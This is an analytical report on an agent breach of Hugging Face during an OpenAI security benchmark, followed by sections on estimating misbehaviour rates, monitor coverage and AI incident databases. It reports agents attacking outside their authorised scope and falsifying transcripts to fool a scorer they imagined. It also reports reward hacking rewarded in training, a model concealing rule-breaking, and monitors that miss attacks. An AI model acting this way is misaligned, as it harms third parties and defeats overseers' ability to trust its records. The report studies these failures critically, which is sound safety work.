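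There is also some evidence that people had warned the company. IAPS's policy briefing *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* cites media reports that OpenAI had heard that its training approach could lead to such an incident. Nguyen and colleagues add that OpenAI has since fired three researchers who raised alarms about its internal processes. These claims are less well documented than the sequence of alerts, most of which OpenAI has admitted in its report.

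The timeline in Nguyen and colleagues' article makes the company look worse than the evidence allows. It places the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under 27 June, when staff let the run continue, but METR counted them between 8 and 13 July, on a board that did not exist in June. The staff on call on 27 June saw something smaller, though nobody has published how much smaller. The argument does not depend on this detail, because the discovery on 5 July was reason enough to keep the tests closed.

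### What the agents did

The evidence against the models comes mainly from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack.

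The agents divided the work among themselves. One agent with a large remaining budget issued hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of these. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. Reward hacking in the narrow sense, where a model cheats to raise its own score, does not explain these sacrifices well. Another possible explanation, which METR mentions, is that OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in certain settings, and an agent may have treated requests on the board as instructions.

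The agents' written reasoning shows that many of them recognised the attack as out of scope. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged the same limit and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In a sample of just 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

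A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). The models could evidently recognise ethical limits and act on them, but they seldom did. METR searched all its transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had tried.

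More than one model behaved this way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July another internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's later Astra, found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. This third model was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, and it had an easier start because OpenAI had not yet removed what the earlier agents had left. But it still used what it found to take control of a server it was not supposed to control.

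Some commentators mainly blame the models. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, the blogger thezvi described "a total failure of alignment training" and called it the failure that matters most, while also blaming OpenAI's infrastructure.

### Impossible tasks and a check that did not exist

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, because the specified flaw in the target program could not be used to reach the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible in this way. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Both figures may be right, because OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was correct, so an impossible task would count as solved if any model had ever obtained its flag by cheating.

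The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the collection but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. This is strong evidence that broken tasks drove agents to the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part the longer it let them work, and some had budgets far larger than any it offers customers.

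An impossible task was not enough by itself, however, since most agents that had one did not end up in the attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If it spread the tasks evenly, even 20,000 agents would have included about 4,400 with an unsolved task, several times the number that ever used the board. This gap does not measure restraint, because many of the rest probably ran out of budget or never found the board, and some ran on other models.

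A mistaken belief about the scoring then led the agents to Hugging Face. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the target. These flags would have given them a perfect score, but the agents did not submit them because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would examine their transcripts for signs of cheating. They broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how to deceive that check, which OpenAI had not switched on.

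This makes the breach partly an accident of the setup. If the agents had been given information about how the scoring worked, they would probably have cheated quietly and left Hugging Face alone. OpenAI would then have had worthless test scores and might not have learned that its models would go this far. The instructions also clearly told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. Anthropic's prompts left the scope open, so its models' behaviour was easier to excuse.

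OpenAI also stresses that it had removed the safeguards it uses in its products. In experiments after the breach, using the system prompt and harness from its products reduced a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by as much as a factor of 100 or more. This preliminary result is good news for customers but less reassuring about research. If a hundredfold reduction had applied directly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and the agents shared a message board, so one agent's discovery was soon available to all the others.

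### What the training had rewarded

OpenAI searched the models' training records to explain why they were so ready to break the rules, and found that they had been rewarded for doing similar things. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a site that offered no way to set one, so it gave itself control of the machine and changed the time directly.

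Such probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant overall, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI had also trained the model during the weeks when the first message board was in use. Anthropic found that reckless or dishonest episodes became rarer as Mythos 5 was trained. The case that training caused the behaviour is therefore considerably stronger for OpenAI's model.

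This evidence is still a correlation. A direct test would be to retrain the model without the faulty exercises, which OpenAI has not reported doing. Anthropic's simulation of the breach provides indirect support. The variant trained to reward hack attacked in 38% of runs, while the eight production models never did, so this kind of training can be enough to make a model attack in at least one setting.

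The absence of attacks by production models is weaker evidence about whether a different developer's models would have avoided the breach. Anthropic describes the scenario as inspired by only parts of the attack chain. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, also designed the test, which used Claude models in an artificial environment. The scale was different too. If the test had included 300 runs, a hypothetical number, zero attacks would be compatible with a true rate of about 1%, at which about 200 of 20,000 agents would attack.

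A more informative experiment would test a safer model in OpenAI's original setup and OpenAI's research model in a repaired one, but nobody has run it. METR could not query the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the breach. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented replays like those Anthropic used to test what affected its own models' choices.

### Investigating with records that the agents had altered

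METR's report contains little about OpenAI's decisions, but this is not evidence that those decisions were sound. OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and METR and OpenAI excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its safeguards and its planned repairs. At OpenAI's request, the investigation did cover whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. Other evidence gives good support to the finding that the impossible tasks had contributed, but an investigation that covers the benchmark's faults and leaves out the company's is bound to give a lopsided account of the setup. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more frightening than its findings.

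OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed it to publish 30 in their original wording. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that some of its judgement calls during editing were affected by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

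METR's findings depended heavily on how much access it had. The roughly 285 transcripts available during its first two visits covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, by OpenAI's later estimate. METR received a nearly complete set of about 1,300 on its third visit, and only then learned that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. The single two-day visit that OpenAI had originally planned would have missed this.

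At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified entries. The agents had developed a way to make the record show one command while the machine ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". Every example METR found was a small and obvious trial. The agents said they were trying to fool a scorer they imagined, and METR saw little sign that they wanted to deceive human investigators. But METR's automated search missed at least one known case, and a more skilful falsification might be undetectable.

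An investigator in this position needs records that the agents could not easily reach. Hugging Face's logs are the best of these, since they come from a different company. The message board provides another check. METR picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 of them to the exact action that had written them, which would be unlikely if agents had rewritten the transcripts on a large scale. Agents could also have altered the board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had again gained administrator access, but METR thinks this is unlikely.

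The agents' motives are less certain than their actions. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to search and summarise them. The copies made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the copy's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no case of the copies misleading it on purpose, but could not rule it out. The figure of 700 attackers also comes from an automated classification, but the overall conclusion would change little unless hundreds of agents had been misclassified.

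OpenAI writes that the agents wanted to find the solutions to their tasks, but METR concludes that they mainly wanted information about the scorer, and that many were already confident that their task had no solution. METR's AI analysts examined 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack and tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. The analysts labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels closely. Both motives were clearly common, but METR's account fits better with the effort the agents put into falsifying records.

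The difference matters because stealing answers is a familiar kind of cheating, whereas an agent that studies how to deceive its grader is working against the checks on its behaviour. The two reports also conflict more directly here. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given it, and guesses that a scorer checking for cheating would have used similar transcripts. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a separate record. OpenAI could settle this by saying which records they use.

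### The dispute over the word "rogue"

A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are now looking into the breach. Nguyen and colleagues object that much of the public language around these inquiries calls the agents "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned". In their view, a model's outputs reflect no intent of its own and result from human decisions, so an investigation that starts with the model's behaviour risks giving the company a defence.

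OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the breach mainly as a security issue and later as the work of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Its technical report calls the breach an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of circumstances. That description is difficult to reconcile with the same report's account of message boards in May, a compromised server in June and rewards for similar conduct throughout training.

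Calling the agents "rogue" implies that they did something nobody had authorised and that nobody could have stopped them. METR's evidence supports the first claim well, but the sequence of alerts is strong evidence against the second, since OpenAI could have kept the tests closed after 5 July. METR's preferred word for the message board, "unsanctioned", has the advantage of implying only the first claim.

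The two camps disagree little about the main events. Nguyen and colleagues do not deny that agents attacked Hugging Face against their instructions, and METR does not claim that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. They differ over which fact an inquiry should start from, which depends on the inquiry's purpose. A regulator deciding whether to penalise OpenAI can judge much of the case from the alerts and the decision to resume, without settling why the models behaved as they did.

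But the study of the models' behaviour has not helped OpenAI's defence as much as Nguyen and colleagues feared, because it produced the evidence that the company had rewarded its models for breaking into places they were not supposed to be. Showing that a model misbehaved does not clear the developer that trained it, much as proving that the brakes failed does not clear a carmaker. This holds however the law eventually treats the difference between causing harm and being liable for it.

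An inquiry that looked only at the sandbox would also miss part of what needs fixing. The stricter isolation in OpenAI's plan, if it works, will prevent another breach by the same route. But it won't make a model less ready to attack whatever it can reach, and many of the agents that OpenAI and its customers use need internet access to be useful.

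## How often does it happen, and how much can one report tell us?

The practical danger of a model's readiness to attack depends partly on how often it leads to harm. The base rate is the number of events divided by the exposure, which is the amount of use in which the event could have happened. Ten harmful runs in a thousand give a base rate of 1%, while ten in a billion give a rate of one in 100 million.

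Incident reports usually describe what happened but omit how much the models were used. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, for example, appeared in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. To calculate a rate from those six cases, a reader would need to know how much work OpenAI's models did in that time and how many other cases the company missed or did not disclose.

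### From events to reports

An event only becomes a report if somebody notices it and somebody publishes it:

reported events = true events × detection rate × publication rate

The number of true events is the exposure multiplied by the base rate. The detection rate is the share of those events that monitoring or review finds, and the publication rate is the share of those findings that reach the public. Any false reports add to the number published.

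Suppose two developers each run 10 million tasks. Developer A's models cause 100 harmful events. It finds 80% of them and publishes half of those, which makes 40 reports. Developer B's models cause 1,000 harmful events, but it finds 5% of them and publishes a tenth of those, which makes five reports. Developer B has ten times as many harmful events but publishes an eighth as many reports.

Reported incidents can rise because a developer is searching more thoroughly, even if its models are behaving no worse. The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests began in January 2026, but the company knew of none until late July. Until then, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts. A chart of its incidents by date of discovery would show a sudden rise in the summer, mainly because Anthropic had started looking for them.

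Without a search, people mostly find the events that do visible damage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes an agent that an Anthropic employee had set to work on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of outdated instructions, it launched further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring any of the agents and learned of them from the deletion, so it might never have known if that agent had copied a file instead. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

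The detection rate can also be close to zero for months without anyone realising. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters designed to prevent help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the logging of their warnings, according to ai.rud.is. This gap affected the detection of misuse by people rather than misconduct by models, but the same reasoning applies, and the absence of warnings in those months was no evidence of good behaviour. Some evidence came later, when Anthropic ran a classifier over the transcripts it had kept and found no concerning misuse.

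### What a single event reveals about the rate

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, independently of every other run. The chance that it never misbehaves in N runs is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that it misbehaves at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, that chance is 63% over a million runs and 95% over three million. A heavily used model will therefore probably misbehave at some point, even if it is very reliable.

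Bayes' rule shows how far one report should move a reader's opinion. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, and a 90% chance that it does so once in a million. The odds on the worse rate are 1 to 9. When the reader learns that the model has misbehaved at least once, they multiply those odds by how many times more likely that news is under the worse rate than under the better one.

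| Runs so far | Chance of at least one event at 1 in 10,000 | Chance at 1 in a million | Belief in the worse rate after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% | 88% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 63% | 15% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | almost 100% | 10% |

After a million runs, the report is only about 1.6 times as likely under the worse rate, so the reader's belief in that rate rises from 10% to about 15%. After 100 runs, it is almost 100 times as likely, and the belief rises to about 92%. For a story picked from AI use worldwide, the number of runs should include every run that could have produced such a story, so the last row is usually the closest.

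The calculation uses only the fact that at least one event occurred. An exact count would be far more informative. At the worse rate of one in 10,000, a million runs should produce about 100 events. If investigators had found every event and there was exactly one, that rate would be practically impossible.

But if the monitoring catches only 1% of events, the reader should expect about one detected event in a million runs at the worse rate and about 0.01 at the better rate. A single detected event would then raise the reader's belief in the worse rate from 10% to about 80%. One known case in a million runs can therefore be good or bad news, depending on what share of events the developer's monitoring catches.

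### Anthropic's transcript searches as rates

In July, Anthropic found six harmful runs among the 141,006 it searched, or about one in 23,500. If the runs were independent, that count would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly one in 64,000 to one in 11,000. But four of the six were attempts at the same exercise. Counting incidents instead of runs gives three, or about one per 47,000 runs, with a range from about one in 230,000 to one in 16,000.

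The number of runs in which a model could have done harm is harder to establish than the number of incidents. Anthropic searched runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. To do harm, a model also needed a connection that was actually open and some reason to look beyond its assigned target, such as the target having gone offline. If only 2,000 (an invented number) of the runs met both conditions, the incident rate among them would be 0.3%.

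The fourth incident, in transcripts that the July search missed, brings the number of harmful runs to seven. The total of 141,006 excludes those transcripts, so the rate of harmful runs can't be calculated by dividing seven by that total. The July search found three of the four incidents known today, so it detected at most 75% of incidents.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to security, and the logs of agents working under other agents. A first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Seven harmful runs in 481 million transcripts is one in 69 million, almost 3,000 times lower than the July rate. The models' behaviour had not changed, but most of the added transcripts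 probably came from settings where a break-in at an outside company was unlikely or impossible. July's figure is therefore the better guide to security exercises, and the larger search is useful mainly as evidence that Anthropic did not have dozens more such cases.

The strength of that evidence depends on the larger search's detection rate. The search found all four incidents, but one with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about one time in 20. Anthropic also knew about all four before the search began. A better check would be to plant invented incidents among the transcripts, some obvious and some subtle, and count how many the search finds.

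Both stages could miss incidents. The first pass would probably miss a case where a model damaged an internal system without accessing the internet. The second relied on a language model's judgement, and Mythos 5's written reasoning had already led one of Anthropic's monitors to treat a real attack as simulated.

The result also depends on the words "similar or worse severity". A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some of them on US government websites. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real site, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Anthropic considers these much less serious than the break-ins. The two reports are consistent, but counting both kinds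 gives more than four incidents.

How a behaviour is defined can change its rate as much as the choice of denominator does. Anthropic's classifiers flagged some form of biased reasoning in about 2% of episodes late in Mythos 5's training. Reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused as simulated were roughly 80 times rarer.

### What zero events can rule out

When N independent runs produce no events, statisticians often use the rule of three to conclude that the true rate is probably below 3/N. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no events would be (1 − p)^N. Setting that chance to 5% gives p of about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

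Anthropic found no further severe cases in 481 million transcripts, so the rule of three would put their rate below one in 160 million. That bound assumes the search catches every case. If it catches only a fraction d of the cases in N transcripts, the bound becomes 3/(d × N). The bound is one in 80 million if the search catches half of all cases, and one in 1.6 million if it catches 1%.

The assumption of independence makes the estimate even less reliable. Developers run the same tasks repeatedly with the same models. If misconduct depends mainly on the task, a million attempts at one harmless task reveal little more than the first few did. All four of the Opus 4.7 runs targeted the same company because the same exercise had led them to it. Suppose that the 481 million transcripts covered 50,000 distinct tasks, again an invented number. The rule would then show only that fewer than about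 one task in 17,000 leads to severe misconduct, and one such task, run thousands of times, could produce many incidents. Anthropic similarly says that, in its own experiments, asking the model more questions at the same moments in a transcript would hardly have improved precision.

Reviewers also draw conclusions from the absence of incidents in public use. In early 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This reasoning is sound for catastrophes, which people would almost certainly notice, but much weaker for quiet sabotage. In January, an early version of the same model had broken into a third party's machine during a test, and nobody at Anthropic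 found out until August. This doesn't contradict METR's assessment, which was about public use, but it shows that a serious event can go unnoticed for seven months.

### From provoked tests to ordinary use

As with replays that start just before a harmful act, an investigator has to multiply the rate from a provoked test by how often its conditions arise:

harmful share of all runs = share of runs with such conditions × rate of harm under those conditions

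Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs of Anthropic's rebuilt security exercise. How often this would happen in ordinary runs depends on how often comparable conditions arise, which nobody knows. If they arose in one run in 1,000, there would be about 820 severe acts per million runs. If they arose in one in 10 million, there would be about one per 12 million runs.

Some of the conditions are common. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and wrong settings. Other conditions, such as instructions to hack something and the removal of product safeguards, occur together mainly in security tests. Anthropic considers the worst behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, which seems right for attacks on outside companies. But developers run security tests many thousands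 of times, so conditions that are rare overall may still arise often in those tests.

Even a comparison between models may not hold in real use. Opus 5 did severe harm in 31% of runs of the same exercise, well below the rate for Mythos 5. But if people gave Opus 5 longer and harder jobs, and it met such conditions three times as often, it would cause slightly more harm in total than Mythos 5.

Two tests of one model can also give very different rates. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed a test of destructive actions 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 25% for Opus 4.5. When Anthropic restarted models partway through coding transcripts, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18 to 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 40 to 48%. Opus 4.6's rate was about ten times Mythos Preview's in the first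 test and about twice in the second. Because Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 in both tests, that finding is more reliable than any of the percentages.

A developer that bases its tests on real work doesn't have to guess how often difficult conditions arise. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI forecast misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. Broken tasks and vague instructions should appear in such a simulation about as often as in the original work. The forecast may be less accurate for customers, whose tasks and permissions differ from those of OpenAI's staff.

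### Rates from routine monitoring

Monitoring actual use comes closest to measuring a base rate directly. The figures below come from Anthropic's monitoring of its own models. A completion is one model response, and when the model is working as an agent, that is often a single step in a long task.

| Model | Behaviour | Share of completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Getting around a restriction | Below 0.01% |
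| Claude Mythos Preview | Raising the permissions of an agent working under it | Below 0.01% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Clearly dishonest behaviour | Below 0.0002% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Transferring data without authorisation | Below 0.0002% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or (more rarely) to access a service illegitimately | Below 0.01% |

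Anthropic describes the rate for Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5's, and says the attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task. Yet Mythos 5 did far worse in the provoked tests. The monitoring figure may be too coarse to show the difference, since "below 0.01%" covers both 0.009% and 0.0009%. The two models may also behave alike in ordinary work and differ only under unusual pressure. In either case, similar monitoring rates are not good evidence that two models are equally safe.

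A rate per completion also looks much smaller than a rate per task. The run in which Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package lasted 1,881 actions. If 0.01% of completions were bad and scattered at random, about 17% of runs that long would contain at least one. Bad completions probably cluster in a few runs, so the true share of affected runs would be lower. A developer could show the true share by publishing both rates.

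The monitors also cover only part of the traffic. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's more thorough monitor, which reads the prompt as well as the response, covers 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents and 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. ai.rud.is notes that the security incidents behind Anthropic's raised risk rating all fell in the second category. Further filtering leaves about 50 cases a week for people to review.

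A small random sample can give a fair estimate of a rate, as polls do, but it is a poor way to catch a particular incident, especially if the monitor is easy to persuade. If Anthropic had sampled 0.2% of Mythos 5's 1,881 actions at random and used the monitor that flagged about 1% of them, the chance of getting even one flag would have been about 4%. The same monitor flagged about half of the actions when the model's reasoning was hidden, which would have raised the chance to about 85%. The weak monitor would therefore have mattered more than the small sample.

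Reviewers can also dismiss real incidents that a monitor has flagged. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. If reviewers treat warnings about misconduct the same way, the published rate will be too low even when the monitor works.

### When a low rate is still serious

A rate of 0.0002% is two in a million. If a developer's agents took a billion actions a day, that rate would mean 2,000 events a day. This would be a nuisance if the events were misleading summaries, but a serious problem if they were unauthorised transfers of customer data.

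Incidents can become more harmful even as they become rarer. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* explains that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model at the time and the one that posed the greatest risk from misalignment. A more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong, its methods are harder to follow, and people tend to supervise it less. In the test of destructive actions, Mythos Preview's failure rate was about 31 times lower than that of Opus 4.5. If companies gave it 100 times as much unsupervised work of the same kind, it would still carry out about three times as many destructive actions as Opus 4.5.

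Concealment makes even rarer events worrying, because it makes the most serious misbehaviour harder to detect. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and tried to hide it. One saw an answer it was not supposed to see, then submitted it with a wider margin of error to make it look less suspicious. Anthropic did not observe this behaviour in the final version.

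Averages also don't show how events are spread over time. Copies of a model share its dispositions, so a flaw that makes one misbehave can affect many on the same day. In the Hugging Face breach, about 700 agents joined a single attack. Those agents might amount to a tiny rate across OpenAI's total use for the year, but Hugging Face had to deal with all of them within a few days.

### Fair comparisons with people and ordinary software

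People and conventional programs also delete databases and exceed their permissions, so an incident rate for AI agents is more useful when compared with the rate for whoever or whatever would otherwise do the work. The comparison is fair if both have the same tasks, access and instructions, and if investigators count the same kinds of harm per completed task. A rate per hour or per action would be misleading, because an agent may take hundreds of small steps in the time an engineer takes a few.

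A fair comparison between agents and people also requires that their mistakes be equally likely to be detected. Developers can keep a transcript of everything an agent does, but few employers have a comparable record of an engineer's commands and private reasoning. An agent might therefore appear to break more rules than a person because its records are better. However, a person who notices a mistake may report it without any monitoring, while very few of the agents in the Hugging Face breach considered alerting a human.

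For the security exercises, the natural comparison is a skilled human player who has the same open internet connection and is also told, falsely, that there is none. In July, Anthropic wrote that a human participant who went to the same lengths as Mythos 5 would probably have realised that this was no longer just an evaluation. That is plausible, since few players would expect an exercise to require buying a phone number with cryptocurrency. It is still a guess, but researchers could test it by giving the exercise to human players on a convincing but sealed copy of the internet.

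Ordinary software is the better comparison for judging whether an agent adds risk to a routine job. A conventional script with excessive permissions can also wipe a live database, but it won't look for another way in when a login fails. A company could compare the two by counting outages per thousand deployments with the same access rights. This kind of figure is needed to assess Amazon's argument that any developer tool could have caused its interruption.

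The most important comparison depends on the decision. A company choosing between an agent and an engineer needs to know the harm per completed task, including the mistakes that reviewers catch. A developer checking whether its training has improved should run the old and new models on the same tasks. A regulator concerned with total damage also has to consider the volume of work, because an agent that causes one-tenth as many incidents per task as a person will still cause more incidents overall if it does 50 times as many tasks.

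## What do counts in public incident databases measure?

Regulators and journalists who want a worldwide total for AI incidents usually use the AI Incident Database or the OECD's monitor. In late 2026 the OECD's total was more than ten times the database's. The two projects find events in different ways and define a single event differently, so the gap is weak evidence about how AI systems behave.

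### Human editors and an automatic news feed

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a news article, court filing or company statement. An editor then decides whether it describes a new incident or one already on file. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, with real harm or a credible near harm, that probably would not have happened in the same way without the AI system.

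This is a but-for test, though Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include its tools, operators and workflows. A record therefore shows that an AI system contributed, but doesn't separate the model's contribution from the setup's. The editors record public allegations without judging who was responsible, so most titles contain a word such as "reportedly" and each record names an "alleged" developer and deployer.

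The rules exclude many events that would interest someone studying model behaviour. Failures that stay inside a test normally don't qualify, so the rules would exclude the blackmail and shutdown experiments but include a security exercise that reached real companies. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If an agent tries to delete a company's records and a built-in permission check blocks the command, the editors would probably leave the event out. The total therefore depends partly on how well safeguards work, and it doesn't measure how often models attempt something harmful.

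The OECD's monitor is largely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups them into events and passes on those about AI. A small language model filters out stories that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. A third model writes the title, summary and other details from three of the articles. All three are OpenAI models, and they also process stories about OpenAI. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

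The OECD's headline total includes hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) as well as incidents. Six of the first 17 entries listed in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* on 2 December 2026 were hazards, including a forecast of collapsing asset prices, a credit-rating agency's stress test and a plan to put a data centre into orbit. The AI Incident Database would class such material as at most an "issue", not an incident.

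| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| How events arrive | Submissions and editors' own searches | Automatic news feed |
| Who classifies them | Human editors | Language models |
| What counts as one | An event or a linked series of events, with any number of reports | A cluster of news articles about the same event |
| Warnings and forecasts | Not counted as incidents | Often counted as hazards |
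| Latest total | Incident numbers up to 1697 (21 September 2026) | About 19,533 incidents and hazards (2 December 2026) |

The OECD's list is also growing much faster than the AI Incident Database. It had about 18,100 entries when the OECD published its count on 6 October, and it gained about 25 a day over the next eight weeks. The AI Incident Database added about 1.6 a day between May and July.

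### One breach in two collections

The AI Incident Database counts the Hugging Face breach as one incident, *Incident 1604*, with 12 reports: eight news articles, three company statements and a technical reconstruction by researchers at Parse, a start-up. The reports do not include METR's investigation, the main public source on the agents' reasoning.

That one incident covers an attack by about 700 agents. In the same three months, the database added two incidents for scams against two Florida families, in which people used AI-generated pictures of the families' missing dogs to demand vet's fees. Both decisions follow the rules, because the dog scams had different victims and dates, but a count of incidents gives the scams twice the weight of the attack.

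The database's record is cautious and mostly accurate, but incomplete. It lists OpenAI and Hugging Face as the harmed parties but leaves out a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company. A Reuters article from 28 July, one of the record's 12 reports, describes how that customer was compromised.

The breach appears in at least two OECD entries. The first, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, has a machine-written summary that names GPT-5.6 Sol but not the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. The summary also states that "no customer data was stolen", which is at best incomplete after Reuters' report about Modal Labs. The OECD generates a summary when it adds the entry, so the text reflects what journalists knew in the first few days. The entry also classes the breach as a disruption of critical infrastructure, which is a strange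 label for a site that hosts AI models and data and doesn't match the economic and reputational harms listed further down.

The second entry, from about a month later, is worse. The summary of the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* attributes attacks on outside platforms, "notably Hugging Face", to models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Only OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and the entry's own explanation of its label mentions only OpenAI. The "US investigation" in the title was an investigation by Alabama. The software seems to have merged several companies' incidents because journalists had covered them in the same articles.

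A reader who relied on that summary would blame Anthropic for a breach it had no part in. The total is also wrong, because the second entry counts the Hugging Face breach again and combines it with other companies' incidents.

### How double counting happens

The OECD adds articles to an existing entry for only four days after an event, and warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. Before creating a new entry, the software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and a language model judges whether any of them describe the same event. This works best for a story that the press covers once. The Hugging Face story stayed in the news for months, with company statements, investigations and lawsuits, and the software could fail to link any new round of coverage to the earlier entries.

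The OECD also lists some much smaller stories more than once. In early October, it listed the same deepfake video of the Indian actress Janhvi Kapoor on two consecutive days. It also had three overlapping entries about attacks on South Korean financial companies, and two of those entries mentioned the same leak of data on 146 housing-loan agents at Hyundai Capital.

In December, the monitor made both kinds of mistake with one event, a breach of Canadian government networks. One entry combined the breach with a British test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated network. The explanation described the test as showing "realized harm", although no real network was breached in it. The Canadian breach also had its own entry.

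News about an old event can also appear as a new incident. On 10 November, the OECD logged Australia's decision to create an AI regulator and classed it as an incident because an OpenAI agent had breached a government website in June. A chart of the entries by date would show an incident in November.

Human editors avoid most of these errors by treating a later lawsuit or official finding as another report of the original incident. Their rules still allow some overlap. Atherton and McGregor permit one record for a coordinated campaign and another for a notable event within it. The overlap helps people find cases, but a researcher who wants a total has to remove it first.

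### Why the total can rise while behaviour stays the same

The AI Index, an annual survey of the field, takes its incident counts from the AI Incident Database. RockCyber, a security consultancy, cites the Index's counts of 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. If AI use doubled from 2024 to 2025 (an invented figure), incidents per unit of use would have fallen by 22%.

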